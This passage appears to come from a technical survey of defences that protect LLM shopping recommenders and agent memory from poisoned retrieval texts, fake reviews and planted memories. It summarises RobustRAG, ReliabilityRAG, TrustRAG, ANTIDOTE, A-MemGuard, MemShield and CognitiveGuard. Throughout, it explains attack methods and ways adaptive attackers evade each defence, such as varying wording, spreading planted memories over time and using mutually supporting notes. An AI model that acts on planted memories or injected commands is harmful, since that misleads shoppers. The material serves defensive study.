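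*PRA-RAG* (2026) sets a proven limit on how far planted texts can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved passages, although it targets false text more than prompt injection. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also filters by consensus, and in one test without an attack it matched the undefended system's accuracy of 0.82.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, select whole documents, so the model can still use their full text:

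1. The model answers from each document alone, and the system discards documents that produce "I don't know".
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the more reliable documents, using their search rank as a guide.
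4. The language model answers the question from the documents in that set.

Suppose five documents describe one kettle. From most to least reliable, they are a laboratory test, a magazine review, the seller's page, a forum post and a blog that the seller paid for. The seller's page and the blog describe the kettle as quiet, while the other three describe it as noisy. The largest consistent set is therefore the test, the review and the forum post. Without the forum post, the two sides would tie at two documents each, and the system would keep the test and the review because they are more reliable.

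If the contradiction test never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are malicious, the chosen set is exactly the honest documents. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the total. Any consistent set with a malicious document must leave out every honest one, so it contains less than half.

Real contradiction tests make mistakes. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for such imperfect tests. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the errors are independent and the error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. In their simulations with ten documents, the method withstood up to about three malicious ones.

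The table gives results for GPT-4o mini with ten documents, one of which contained a planted command. The question scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are out of 100.

| Method | Questions: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in last document | Biographies: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in last document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
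| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG scored higher than RobustRAG throughout and lost little accuracy when there was no attack. It is weakest when the malicious document ranks first. A version for 50 documents repeatedly samples small groups and favours higher-ranked documents. With this version, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded about 22% of the time when the malicious document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top of a web search is hard. In a shop, however, search rank often depends on how well a listing's wording matches the request, and the seller chooses that wording. A shop using this method should therefore rank documents by credibility instead.

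Shen and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They had the malicious document give both the true and the false answer ("A or B"), because the contradiction test rarely flags that as conflicting with A. When the document was ranked first, it entered the chosen set in 72.4% of cases, up from 61.4%. Accuracy did not fall, since the model usually picked the answer that the other documents supported. A seller may not need this trick, because much sales talk contradicts nothing. For example, a moving story about how a kettle changed someone's mornings does not conflict with reviews that call the kettle noisy.

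### Grouping suspiciously similar texts

An attacker who generates several passages to answer the same question tends to produce near-copies, whose embeddings lie close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity as a sign of coordination. It first divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster if its texts are suspiciously alike, using word overlap as a second check. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining texts and discards those that conflict or don't help. It answers from either that information or the texts, whichever it rates as more reliable.

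They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions people had typed into Google. The table shows how often the attacker's false answer won.

| Poison rate | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one planted text) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

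Clustering does little against a single planted text, which has no near-copies. RobustRAG fails once planted texts outnumber honest ones, but the full TrustRAG still works at a poison rate of 100%. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly with no retrieved text, so much of TrustRAG's success probably comes from the model's own knowledge, which would not cover a kettle released a week ago.

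An attacker can also vary the wording of the planted texts. Shen and colleagues criticise TrustRAG for assuming that malicious texts form their own cluster, because attackers have an incentive to make them resemble legitimate ones. When Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted texts, attacks on another model succeeded at most 9% of the time. That test used the full TrustRAG defence, so it doesn't show how well clustering alone would have worked.

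*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested RAGDefender, another defence that looks for similar passages, against an attacker who made the planted passages less alike. RAGDefender resisted this attacker better than the existing defences it was compared with. In a test with ten planted passages for every honest one, it cut the attack success rate from 0.99 to 0.18.

### Why a list of products is different

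In question answering, honest passages should mostly agree, but listings for ten different kettles share no common answer. If a model reads each listing alone and names the best quiet kettle, it will usually name the one that listing describes.

RobustRAG would then have ten answers and a threshold of two, so it would drop every product name that appeared in only one answer. ReliabilityRAG might treat all ten answers as contradicting one another, in which case the largest consistent set would be a single listing and the tie-break would choose the one ranked first. TrustRAG could remove the listings of honest resellers who had all copied the manufacturer's description.

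The guarantees for majority voting don't carry over directly to recommenders. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that they apply when the votes settle one decision, whereas retrieval has to choose several documents. A recommender choosing a top ten has the same problem, because even a correct vote on which kettle is quietest fills only one of the ten places.

Many claims also have only one source, so voting cannot check them. For example, the seller may be the only source for a new kettle's noise level, steel thickness or cord length. Other listings cannot confirm or contradict these figures if they don't describe that kettle.

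### Checking one attribute of one item

A shop can use these methods if it asks a narrower question than which kettle is best. For each review, it can ask, "Does the writer find this kettle quiet, noisy or neither?" The answers concern the same product and come from a fixed list, so the shop can count them.

RobustRAG's voting condition then applies to each attribute of each item. If honest reviews call a kettle noisy by a margin of five, a seller needs five fake reviews to tie the vote and six to win it, assuming the shop counts every review. The guarantee can extend to the ranking if ordinary code sorts the kettles by these results. If the fake reviews are too few to change any result for the seller's kettle, its position stays the same. This no longer holds if a language model rereads the reviews before ranking.

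The shop also has to watch which reviews its vote counts. Suppose a kettle has 200 honest reviews and ten fake ones, but the system reads only the ten that best match "quiet kettle". The seller can word the fakes to fill all ten places, so the honest reviews are never counted. Sampling reviews at random, or reading them all in advance, would avoid this.

Honest reviewers also disagree more than encyclopaedia pages do. A kettle may seem loud to someone in a studio flat but hardly noticeable to someone with a separate kitchen. ReliabilityRAG's proof assumes that honest documents agree, so on matters of taste the method would discard honest minority opinions along with the fakes. It is better suited to measurable claims, such as capacity or weight.

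Outside sources help when a product has few reviews. A shop could compare the seller's 38-decibel figure with the manufacturer's data sheet, a laboratory test and other retailers' pages. Retailers that copied the seller's figure add no independent evidence, so the shop should look for signs of a separate measurement. If it finds none, it can label the figure as the seller's claim and give it less weight in the ranking.

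### How ANTIDOTE handles reviews

Hou and colleagues built ANTIDOTE for shopping agents, so it starts from products and reviews. They collected 2,085 products in 20 categories and 131,459 reviews from JD and Taobao, two of China's largest shopping sites. They estimate that only about 20% of review text concerns product attributes, based on 10,000 reviews in four categories in which a language model marked the relevant passages.

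ANTIDOTE's Sieve module removes the generic praise that Hou and colleagues had used to lift last-ranked products, and merges what remains:

1. A language model breaks each review into claims, each with an attribute, an observation and a positive or negative sign. "Boils fast but rattles" gives two claims. "Best purchase ever" gives none.
2. The model assigns claims with the same meaning to a shared label, so "hardly makes a sound" and "very quiet" count as the same claim.
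3. For each label, the system records whether at least one positive claim exists and whether at least one negative claim exists. It keeps no counts.
4. The ranking model reads these records, along with the product's structured details, in place of the reviews.

When Hou and colleagues added generic praise to every review of the last-ranked product, it rose only two places with Sieve. When they removed the merging step, the product rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. The extraction step should have discarded praise that mentioned no attribute, so the model probably turned some of it into claims.

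They also tested praise written by an attacker who knew how Sieve worked, and the product rose five places with GPT-5.5 and seven with Qwen3.5. But the attacker could not mention attributes, which ruled out the obvious way around the defence. A separate test allowed invented attribute claims. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product rose as more of its reviews contained these claims.

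| Model and share of reviews altered | No defence | Warning in the prompt | SCI-Defense | SafeGEO | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 20% | 13 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, 60% | 28 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5, 100% | 40 | 37 | 32 | 30 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, 20% | 18 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, 60% | 33 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, 100% | 44 | 39 | 35 | 30 | 16 |

The lists held about 50 products, so a rise of 40 places moves the last one close to the top ten, while a rise of 14 leaves it in the bottom half. Sieve's advantage comes almost entirely from stopping repetition. At 20%, it did little better than the other defences because the invented claims had already entered the record, and Sieve does not check whether a claim is true. An attacker who understood this could make each fake review praise a different feature, such as a quiet boil, a light body or a cool handle,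 so that each claim would get its own entry.

ANTIDOTE's other module, Forage, deals with honest products that never reach the ranking model. Shop searches often return similar items from a few brands, and no ranking method can recommend a product that the search left out. Forage looks for features that are rare among the items found so far. It gives each feature v an exposure score:

exposure of v = sum of h(i) over every item i that has v

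Here h(i) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely item i matches the dominant pattern of features in the results. A language model picks one of the ten features with the lowest exposure and adds it to the search. After four extra searches, the pool holds up to 50 products.

Forage's results on JD covered 24% of the features listed for a category, compared with 16% for the same number of searches with random extra terms. This broader coverage gives good alternatives a chance to compete with a promoted product, but Hou and colleagues warn that the extra searches can also bring in unreliable content.

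The next table shows what each module adds for a basic recommender using GPT-5.5 on Taobao, with no attack. Precision is the share of the ten recommendations that a judge considered relevant.

| System | Precision | NDCG | Tokens per request | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recommender | 0.5597 | 0.7236 | 87,000 | 20 |
| With Forage | 0.5746 | 0.7403 | 134,000 | 32 |
| With Sieve | 0.5714 | 0.7260 | 150,000 | 23 |
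| With both | 0.5822 | 0.7465 | 197,000 | 34 |

ANTIDOTE raised precision by 3 to 6% across five recommenders, two models and both sites. The judge was a language model and the shoppers were 100 invented profiles, so these gains may not match what real customers would notice. The full system uses more than twice as many tokens as the basic one. A shop could reduce the delay by preparing Sieve's records in advance, since they depend on the reviews, not the shopper's request.

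### When reviewers disagree or collude

Merging repeated claims has a drawback when honest reviewers disagree. Suppose six honest reviewers call the week-old kettle noisy and one calls it quiet. The seller then adds fake reviews that call it quiet.

| Reviews | Majority vote | Sieve's record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 noisy, 1 quiet (all honest) | Noisy, 6 to 1 | Positive and negative |
| The same plus 5 fake "quiet" reviews | Tie, 6 to 6 | Positive and negative |
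| The same plus 6 fake "quiet" reviews | Quiet, 7 to 6 | Positive and negative |

Neither flooding nor an honest majority affects Sieve's record. Hou and colleagues chose this deliberately, instructing the model to keep both signs when reviews conflict rather than average them or take a majority vote. The ranking model therefore receives the same noise record for this kettle as for one that six people called quiet and one called noisy.

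A single fake review can then matter more than it would in a vote. If all seven honest reviewers had called the kettle noisy, the seller would need seven fakes to tie a vote, but only one to add a positive entry to Sieve's record. A rival could likewise use one fake complaint to put a negative entry beside a hundred honest compliments. Hou and colleagues tested attempts to promote a product but not attempts to damage one.

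A shop could reduce the effect of large counts, for example by using logarithms. That narrows the gap without changing which side is ahead, so seven "quiet" reviews would still beat six "noisy" ones. Counting linked accounts as one reviewer would help more. If the shop could tell that the six fake "quiet" reviews came from one group, "noisy" would lead six to two.

It is hard to tell which reviews come from a coordinated group. Similar wording is weak evidence, since honest buyers also write "very quiet" and a seller can have a language model vary the fakes. The shop's own records are more useful because they can show accounts that share a payment card or keep reviewing the same sellers' products. These records can still mislead, since housemates share an address and a one-day sale produces a burst of honest reviews a week later. Limiting a suspected group to one vote does less harm than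 deleting its reviews, because the reviews still count for something if the group is honest.

### Ranking with one text left out

A shop can also measure how much a product's position depends on a single text. It ranks the items, removes the text and ranks them again:

influence of a text = position without it − position with it

If the tenth kettle ranks third with its seller's description and ninth with only its structured details, the description has an influence of six. A negative number means the text lowers the product's position. Paeng's earbud test made a similar comparison by replacing the document containing the planted command with a review of another brand.

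This check needs no second source, so it can cover claims that only the seller makes. However, it shows only that the text influenced the ranking, which honest text can also do. For example, removing an honest description should lower the kettle's rank if no other source gives its capacity. A large change in rank is a reason to find the sentence that caused it. If that sentence gives a noise figure that nobody else has measured, the shop can ask the seller for evidence.

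Testing ten descriptions takes ten extra rankings, and testing a dozen reviews for each product takes 120 more. A language model can also rank the same products differently from one run to the next, so the shop would have to repeat each ranking to separate the text's effect from chance. It could save money by testing only the products in the top three, or those that rose sharply in the ranking after an edit. There appear to be no published tests of this check on recommenders, so its error rate is unknown.

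Colluding reviewers can evade a check that removes one review at a time. If six fake reviews all call a kettle quiet, removing any one changes little because the other five still support the claim. The shop would have to remove the whole group at once, so it would first need to know which accounts belong together.

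## Screening what enters memory and what is recalled

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants. Their websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

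Microsoft traced the practice to public tools that generate the buttons. According to *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud* (de Wet, 2026), the prompt engineer behind one of these tools, CiteMET, never intended the word "remember" to be coercive. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred when Microsoft checked.

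These buttons get around the separation of instructions from item text, because the link puts the company's words in the visitor's message. A model trained on an instruction hierarchy would give those words the user's authority. Once stored, the note works like a credibility weight that the company has set for itself. Microsoft warns that an assistant may then extend the same trust to comments and forum posts on the company's site.

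Microsoft advises users to look through their stored memories and delete any they don't remember creating. That works for a planted note that names a company, but a planted note can also read like an ordinary preference, so a recommender needs its own checks both when it writes a memory and when it recalls one. Checks at writing can be slow because the shopper already has an answer. Checking at recall keeps the shopper waiting, but the system then knows the request and can test how the memory changes the result.

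### Rules for what may be written

The protection that takes the least work is a fixed rule about which sources can write to which memory fields. An agent might keep separate fields for what the shopper said, what the shopper did, what sources claim about items, and what the agent inferred. The table shows how a shop with these fields might treat five notes.

| Candidate note | Where it came from | Decision |
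|---|---|---|
| "Wants a kettle under £50" | The shopper typed it | Store as a stated preference |
| "Bought the week-old kettle" | The order record | Store as an event |
| "38 decibels at full boil" | The seller's listing | Store with the item, as the seller's claim |
| "Values near-silent appliances above price" | The agent inferred it after reading the listing | Quarantine |
| "Trusts this brand's buying guides" | A link filled in the request | Discard, or ask the shopper |

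The fourth row matters most, because it stops the agent from turning item text into a user preference during reflection. Quarantine means the agent keeps the note but does not use it for ranking. The agent can release the note when it gets evidence that does not depend on the seller, such as the shopper sorting by noise level on a later visit. Another purchase from the same seller should not count, since the same sales talk could have prompted it.

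If the note would change the results of the current request, the agent can ask the user whether quietness matters more than price. The question should not mention the seller or repeat the listing's wording. Asking about every note would annoy users, and many would probably start agreeing without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about notes that would move an item into or out of the top few places.

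Many of the preferences that AgentCF infers through reflection are genuine, and a strict version of this rule would hold those back too. Its effect on recommendation quality appears to be untested. The rule also requires a record of what the agent had read when it drew each inference.

Checking a memory against fixed rules takes almost no time. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) measured 1.3 microseconds for one such check, run before an agent acts on a memory, and about two seconds for a call to an LLM judge.

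### Scoring each candidate

For notes that the fixed rules don't settle, a shop can have an LLM judge score the content. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built three write policies for office assistants that read email, as part of a defence called AM-Sentry. In the middle policy, the judge gives each note four scores from 0 to 1, for its usefulness in future tasks (utility), its reliability (trust), its type and its origin. Ordinary code then calculates:

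usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy stores a note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The table applies the suggested scores to notes from three kinds of source.

| Type of note | Vulnerability: client (origin 0.5) | Untrusted sender (0.2) | Unknown (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.80, rejected | 1.00, rejected |
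| Workflow (0.7) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70, rejected |
| Preference (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact details (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact (0.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every preference passes the vulnerability test, regardless of who wrote it, so the policy would store "values near-silent appliances above price" from an unknown source as long as the judge rated the note useful. Torres and colleagues tested the policy against emails and calendar invitations that stated false facts in a polite tone, and it still stored at least 70% of the poisoned notes on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

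The strictest policy worked much better. Its judge answers seven questions, including whether the note could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A bad score on the first question rejects the note outright. A second judge then checks the scores and the source details for signs that the note's text misled the first judge. On three of the four models tested, this policy stored an average of 15% of the poisoned notes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did not handle the format well, it stored 77%.

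Torres and colleagues also added a screen at recall. It drops a memory that is irrelevant to the request, contains instructions for the agent, makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source or contradicts trusted information. With the strictest policy and this screen, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama, compared with about 60% without a defence. The agents' answers lost at most 0.04 on a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The attackers did not know about the defence, and all tests took place in a simulated office.

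A shop could not use the strictest policy unchanged, because every useful preference changes what a recommender does, so screening with the first question would reject honest notes as well as planted ones. It might be better to ask whether the note changes the ranking in favour of whoever supplied the text.

Judges' accuracy also depends heavily on an attack's tone. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the attacks written as commands but only 6% of the polite ones. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini caught every poisoned entry in one collection because the entries contained blatant commands, and warns that milder wording could fool it. *MEMSAD* suggests first running a detector that looks for unusual embeddings in under a millisecond, then sending only borderline entries to the judge, which takes about 1.2 seconds per entry.

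The judge can also sanitize a note instead of keeping or rejecting it whole. One of the defences tested in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory writing, can do this, turning "bought the kettle, always show this brand first" into "bought the kettle". Some products rewrite every note. *MEMSAD* found that rewriting by Mem0, a commercial memory system, completely stopped the retrieval of text that one attack had optimised word by word. The rewriting added about three seconds per entry. But the polite false facts in Torres and colleagues' tests still entered Mem0's memory in most trials.

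### Trust scores that fade with age

A system can also keep a trust score with each memory and lower it over time, on the theory that old information is more likely to be wrong. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attackers were ordinary users whose questions tried to make the agent swap one patient's records for another's. The defence works as follows:

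1. A guard model gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code is safe, relevant to the question and produces the right answer.
2. Further checks adjust the score, for example by looking for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another's.
3. The system stores the memory only if the score is high enough.
4. At recall, the system reduces each score according to the memory's age and leaves out any memory that falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by trust and by similarity to the question.

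The defence failed in opposite ways on two models.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among those rejected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Score of those stored | None stored | 1.0 |
| Poisoned memories stored | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o mini, the agent ended up with an empty memory, which is safe but useless. With Gemini, it stored 54 poisoned memories and 28 harmless ones. All 82 had the same perfect score, so a different threshold would not have separated them, and the filter at recall would have removed none of them at its usual threshold of 0.5. A memory could get a perfect score by giving a plausible reason for redirecting the patient number. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence rather than the memory's safety.

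Fading does not separate them either. Suppose trust halves every 90 days:

effective trust = initial trust × 2^(−age in days / 90)

The trust scores of a planted memory and a genuine one from the same day decay at the same rate, and with a threshold of 0.5 both memories disappear after 90 days. Until then, a planted note from yesterday outranks a genuine preference from last month. A shopper's budget for a kettle goes out of date quickly, but a nickel allergy does not, so a shop should set a separate decay rate for each type of note and renew a note's score when the shopper confirms the note.

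A shop would also lack one of the inputs available for the hospital agent, a correct answer to compare with, because nobody can look up whether a shopper really values silence above price. A score based on content alone is easy to get around once the agent has rewritten the claim. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports tests in which attackers beat content-based trust scores 68% of the time when the false memory had first passed through a step such as summarisation.

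Legitimate memories gave better protection than the scores did. The attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient. The success rate fell because the agent recalled only three memories, and the legitimate ones usually matched the question better. When the agent recalled ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time. New customers have few or no stored memories, so their recommendations are probably the easiest to manipulate, and a shop should apply its strictest write rules to them.

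### Comparing recalled memories with each other

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, argue that checking memories one at a time will always miss some, because a poisoned memory may look harmless until a particular request comes along. They cite an earlier benchmark in which LLM detectors missed 66% of poisoned memories. Their defence compares what different memories lead the agent to do:

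1. The agent recalls several memories for the request, four by default.
2. For each memory alone, the model explains how that memory bears on the request. The system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, such as shopper → dislikes → noise → rules out → kettle.
3. It measures how far each chain departs from the others, and drops any memory whose chain departs by more than a set threshold.
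4. It saves the rejected chain in a separate store of lessons, as an example of bad reasoning.
5. The agent makes a plan from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise it.

The lessons are meant to break a cycle in which the agent acts on a poisoned memory, saves the outcome as a success and becomes more likely to rely on the next poisoned memory.

*A-MemGuard* reports cutting attack success by more than 95%, but the figure depends on where in the process success is measured. The table shows results for an agent that handles health records, with two models and two memory search methods.

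| Model and search method | Poisoned memory gets through | Attack succeeds end to end | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 3, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

More than a third of attacks still succeeded in two of the four set-ups. On general-knowledge questions, the end-to-end attack success rate fell by 5 to 19 percentage points, to between 18% and 43%. An LLM auditor did worse. It blocked more than half of the poisoned health-record memories, but every attack still succeeded in three of the four set-ups.

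The consensus check works better as the agent recalls more memories. The end-to-end rate fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite because their agent had no defence in that test, so each extra memory was another chance to read a poisoned one. With a consensus check, extra memories help as long as most of them are not poisoned.

The store of lessons mattered more for accuracy than for security. Removing it raised the attack rate only from 36.2% to 40.6%, but accuracy on normal tasks fell from 63.8% to 38.3%. Accuracy also fell, to 46.8%, when the agent looked up eight lessons per plan instead of four.

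Consensus checks are hard to apply to recommenders. Torres and colleagues point out that such a check cannot work on a memory made up of facts, because there are no lines of reasoning to compare. A shopper's memory may hold one note about a nickel allergy and a dozen about price. When the shopper asks for a kettle, the allergy note matters most, but it leads to a different conclusion from all the others. A shop could exempt stated preferences from the check and apply it only to the agent's inferences.

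The other weakness is that planted memories can form the consensus. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with forged records of earlier decisions, followed by more records that cited the first ones. In a shopping test, the attack made the agent skip comparing products and buy the attacker's target in 48% of trials with no defence and 38% with a simplified version of A-MemGuard. With 50 trials each, the difference is five purchases, which could be chance. On health records, the attack succeeded every time with or without A-MemGuard. If the planted memories are in the majority, the check would discard the genuine memory and could save its reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid.

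Their own defence, SENTINEL, checks for signs of forgery when the agent writes a memory, such as stock phrases, formulaic openings and claims of a perfect record. It cut the shopping attack's success rate to 0% and rejected none of 326 legitimate records. But the list of phrases came from the attack's own templates, and SENTINEL gave little protection once the attacker paraphrased them. One check that should transfer well to shops compares the number of earlier cases cited in a record with the number actually in memory. For example, a shop can count a shopper's orders to verify a note that they have chosen a brand fifteen times.

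### Looking for coordinated notes

An attacker who plants several memories often leaves a pattern in who wrote them and when. MemShield looks for that pattern without reading the text. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, take the k memories that an agent has recalled for a request and calculate three numbers:

burst = pairs of memories written close together in time / all pairs

writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers / k)

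context overlap = largest number of memories with the same context tag / k

A context tag might be the session in which the agent wrote the memory. In Deshmukh and colleagues' example, an agent recalls four memories. One writer added three of them within four seconds in the same session, and the fourth is an old encyclopaedia entry. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so burst is 0.50. Writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, and context overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. A formula fitted to labelled examples combines these values into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the whole batch without calling a language model.

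If the score is below the threshold, an LLM judge rates how likely each memory is to be malicious, and the system uses the highest rating. As with SCI-Defense, each judge needs its own threshold. The system runs the judge on N clean batches and sets the threshold just high enough that few of them would cross it. If new clean batches resemble the calibration set, the false positive rate is at most:

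α + 1 / (N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and 30 clean batches, the limit is about 8.2%. Calibration also shows when a judge is useless. Mistral-7B rated so many harmless memories as almost certainly malicious that its threshold rose to 1.0, after which it flagged nothing.

Across 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, the judge alone caught an average of 38% of poisoned batches, and MemShield caught 99%. The three metadata numbers also caught 99% without the judge, so they account for almost all of MemShield's detections. The false positive rate averaged 9.6%, slightly above the limit, and exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend calibrating on at least 200 clean batches.

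They also report 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every memory. This reduction arose because 60 of every 90 batches in the test were poisoned, and the metadata check handled nearly all of those without calling the judge. A clean batch still requires one judge call per memory, so the reduction would almost disappear in a shop where almost every batch is clean. Since the judge added so little detection, a shop could reasonably use the metadata check alone.

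In a recommender, these scores can make honest shopping look like poisoning. Suppose a shopper furnishes a flat in one evening and the agent saves four notes about it to memory. The notes share a writer, a session and a time, so burst is 1, writer overlap is 0.75 and context overlap is 1, all higher than in the poisoned example. Because the agent writes every note in a shopper's memory, "writer" has to mean the seller, reviewer or shopper whose words led to the note. Writer overlap can then help distinguish a planted set, which draws on one seller, from an evening of honest shopping, which draws on many.

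MemShield cannot detect a single planted memory, and it caught only 73% of batches that contained two. Attackers who knew which three features it measures reduced detection to 73% by using several writers, to 87% by spreading the memories over time, and to 47% by evading all three features. Deshmukh and colleagues note that memories that evade all three no longer look coordinated. That may still be good enough for a seller, since planted memories can promote the same product without looking related.

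### Rerunning the plan without a memory

CognitiveGuard is a two-stage defense that Qian built to stop the poisoned photographs used in Visual Inception. It tests how each memory affects the agent's plan.

The first stage cleans every image at upload. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adds a little noise to the image and then removes it, which is meant to remove the attacker's faint alterations as well. The system stops when the cleaned image is close to the average of the user's earlier, trusted images and repeated runs give stable results. New users have no earlier images, so the system compares their uploads with a typical image for the category, which may work less well. Cleaning takes 0.3 seconds per image.

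The second stage runs when the agent answers a request:

1. The agent recalls five memories and makes a plan.
2. For each memory in turn, the system removes it and has the agent plan again.
3. A small language model turns both plans into embeddings, and the system calculates the divergence: 1 − cosine similarity(plan with the memory, plan without it).
4. It flags the memory if the divergence is above 0.7.
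5. An LLM judge also rates the memory's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, by majority vote over three calls. A rating of 1 or 2 also raises a flag.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded because of the poisoned memory.

| Defence | Attack success | Added at upload | Added per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | None | None |
| Provenance tracking | 79.8% | None | 0.08 s |
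| Image cleaning alone | 45.2% | 0.3 s | None |
| CognitiveGuard, memories tested in sequence | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s |
| CognitiveGuard, memories tested in parallel | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Lighter version, smaller model and three memories | 12.1% | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

Parallel testing shortens the wait but requires just as much extra planning. Qian suggests saving money by running the second stage only for expensive or sensitive requests, such as those involving products over $100, health or finance. Image cleaning would then be the only check on a seller of £35 kettles.

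The provenance baseline recorded who uploaded each image and when, and checked whether anyone had changed the file since. The check found no changes because the attacker had altered the photograph before uploading it through an ordinary account. This result concerns only the detection of tampering and gives little evidence about whether such records help a shop find and remove the damage later.

The false positive rate was 3.2%. If that is the rate for each recalled memory and errors are independent, about 15% of requests would have at least one legitimate memory flagged. Lowering the divergence threshold to 0.5 cut attack success to 5.1% but raised the false positive rate to 12.4%. At a threshold of 0.9, attack success was 28.5% and the false positive rate was 0.9%. The default settings worked less well on healthcare requests, where attack success was 18.5% and the false positive rate was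 8.2%. Recalibrating reduced these to 9.7% and 3.5%.

Qian also tested attackers who designed images to defeat CognitiveGuard. Images built to survive the cleaning step succeeded 14.7% of the time, and those built to keep the divergence low succeeded 12.3% of the time. Combining these methods with one that kept the memory relevant to the request raised the success rate to 18.4%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence, including the judge's voting procedure, succeeded 24.7% of the time. CognitiveGuard still blocked most of these attacks, but its failure rate was three times that of the standard test.

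These experiments took place in a simulated shop with scripted users, over 1,000 sessions of shopping, interior design and travel planning. A real shop would have far more memories and less predictable customers.

The divergence measure may suit some recommendations poorly. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags two plans only if their cosine similarity is below 0.3, so they must be about quite different things. If a planted memory only replaces one 1.7-litre kettle with another, the two plans will read almost the same. But an honest note about a nickel allergy could change the plan completely and trigger a flag. A shop could instead compare the two ranked lists and check whether the same seller gains each time. That would catch the swapped kettle, though the allergy note would still need an exemption as something the shopper had said.

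### When two planted memories support each other

Removing one memory at a time can miss planted notes that support each other, just as leaving out one review at a time can miss colluding reviewers. Suppose a seller plants note A, "prefers this brand for the kitchen", and note B, "was very happy with this brand's toaster". Either note is enough to make the agent recommend the seller's kettle, so removing only one doesn't change the recommendation.

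| Planted notes that the agent reads | Kettle it recommends |
|---|---|
| A and B | The seller's |
| B only, after removing A | The seller's |
| A only, after removing B | The seller's |
| Neither | Another brand's |

Removing either note alone leaves the recommendation unchanged, so both notes get a divergence near zero and look harmless. Qian found that a second planted memory with the same goal made the attack stronger. Removing one planted memory lowered the rate at which recommendations matched the attacker's goal by 75.4 percentage points, and removing a pair lowered it by 82.1. Qian left a full study of joint removals to future work because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five memories need five single removals, and testing every pair takes ten more, which would add about 13 seconds at the speed of the sequential version.

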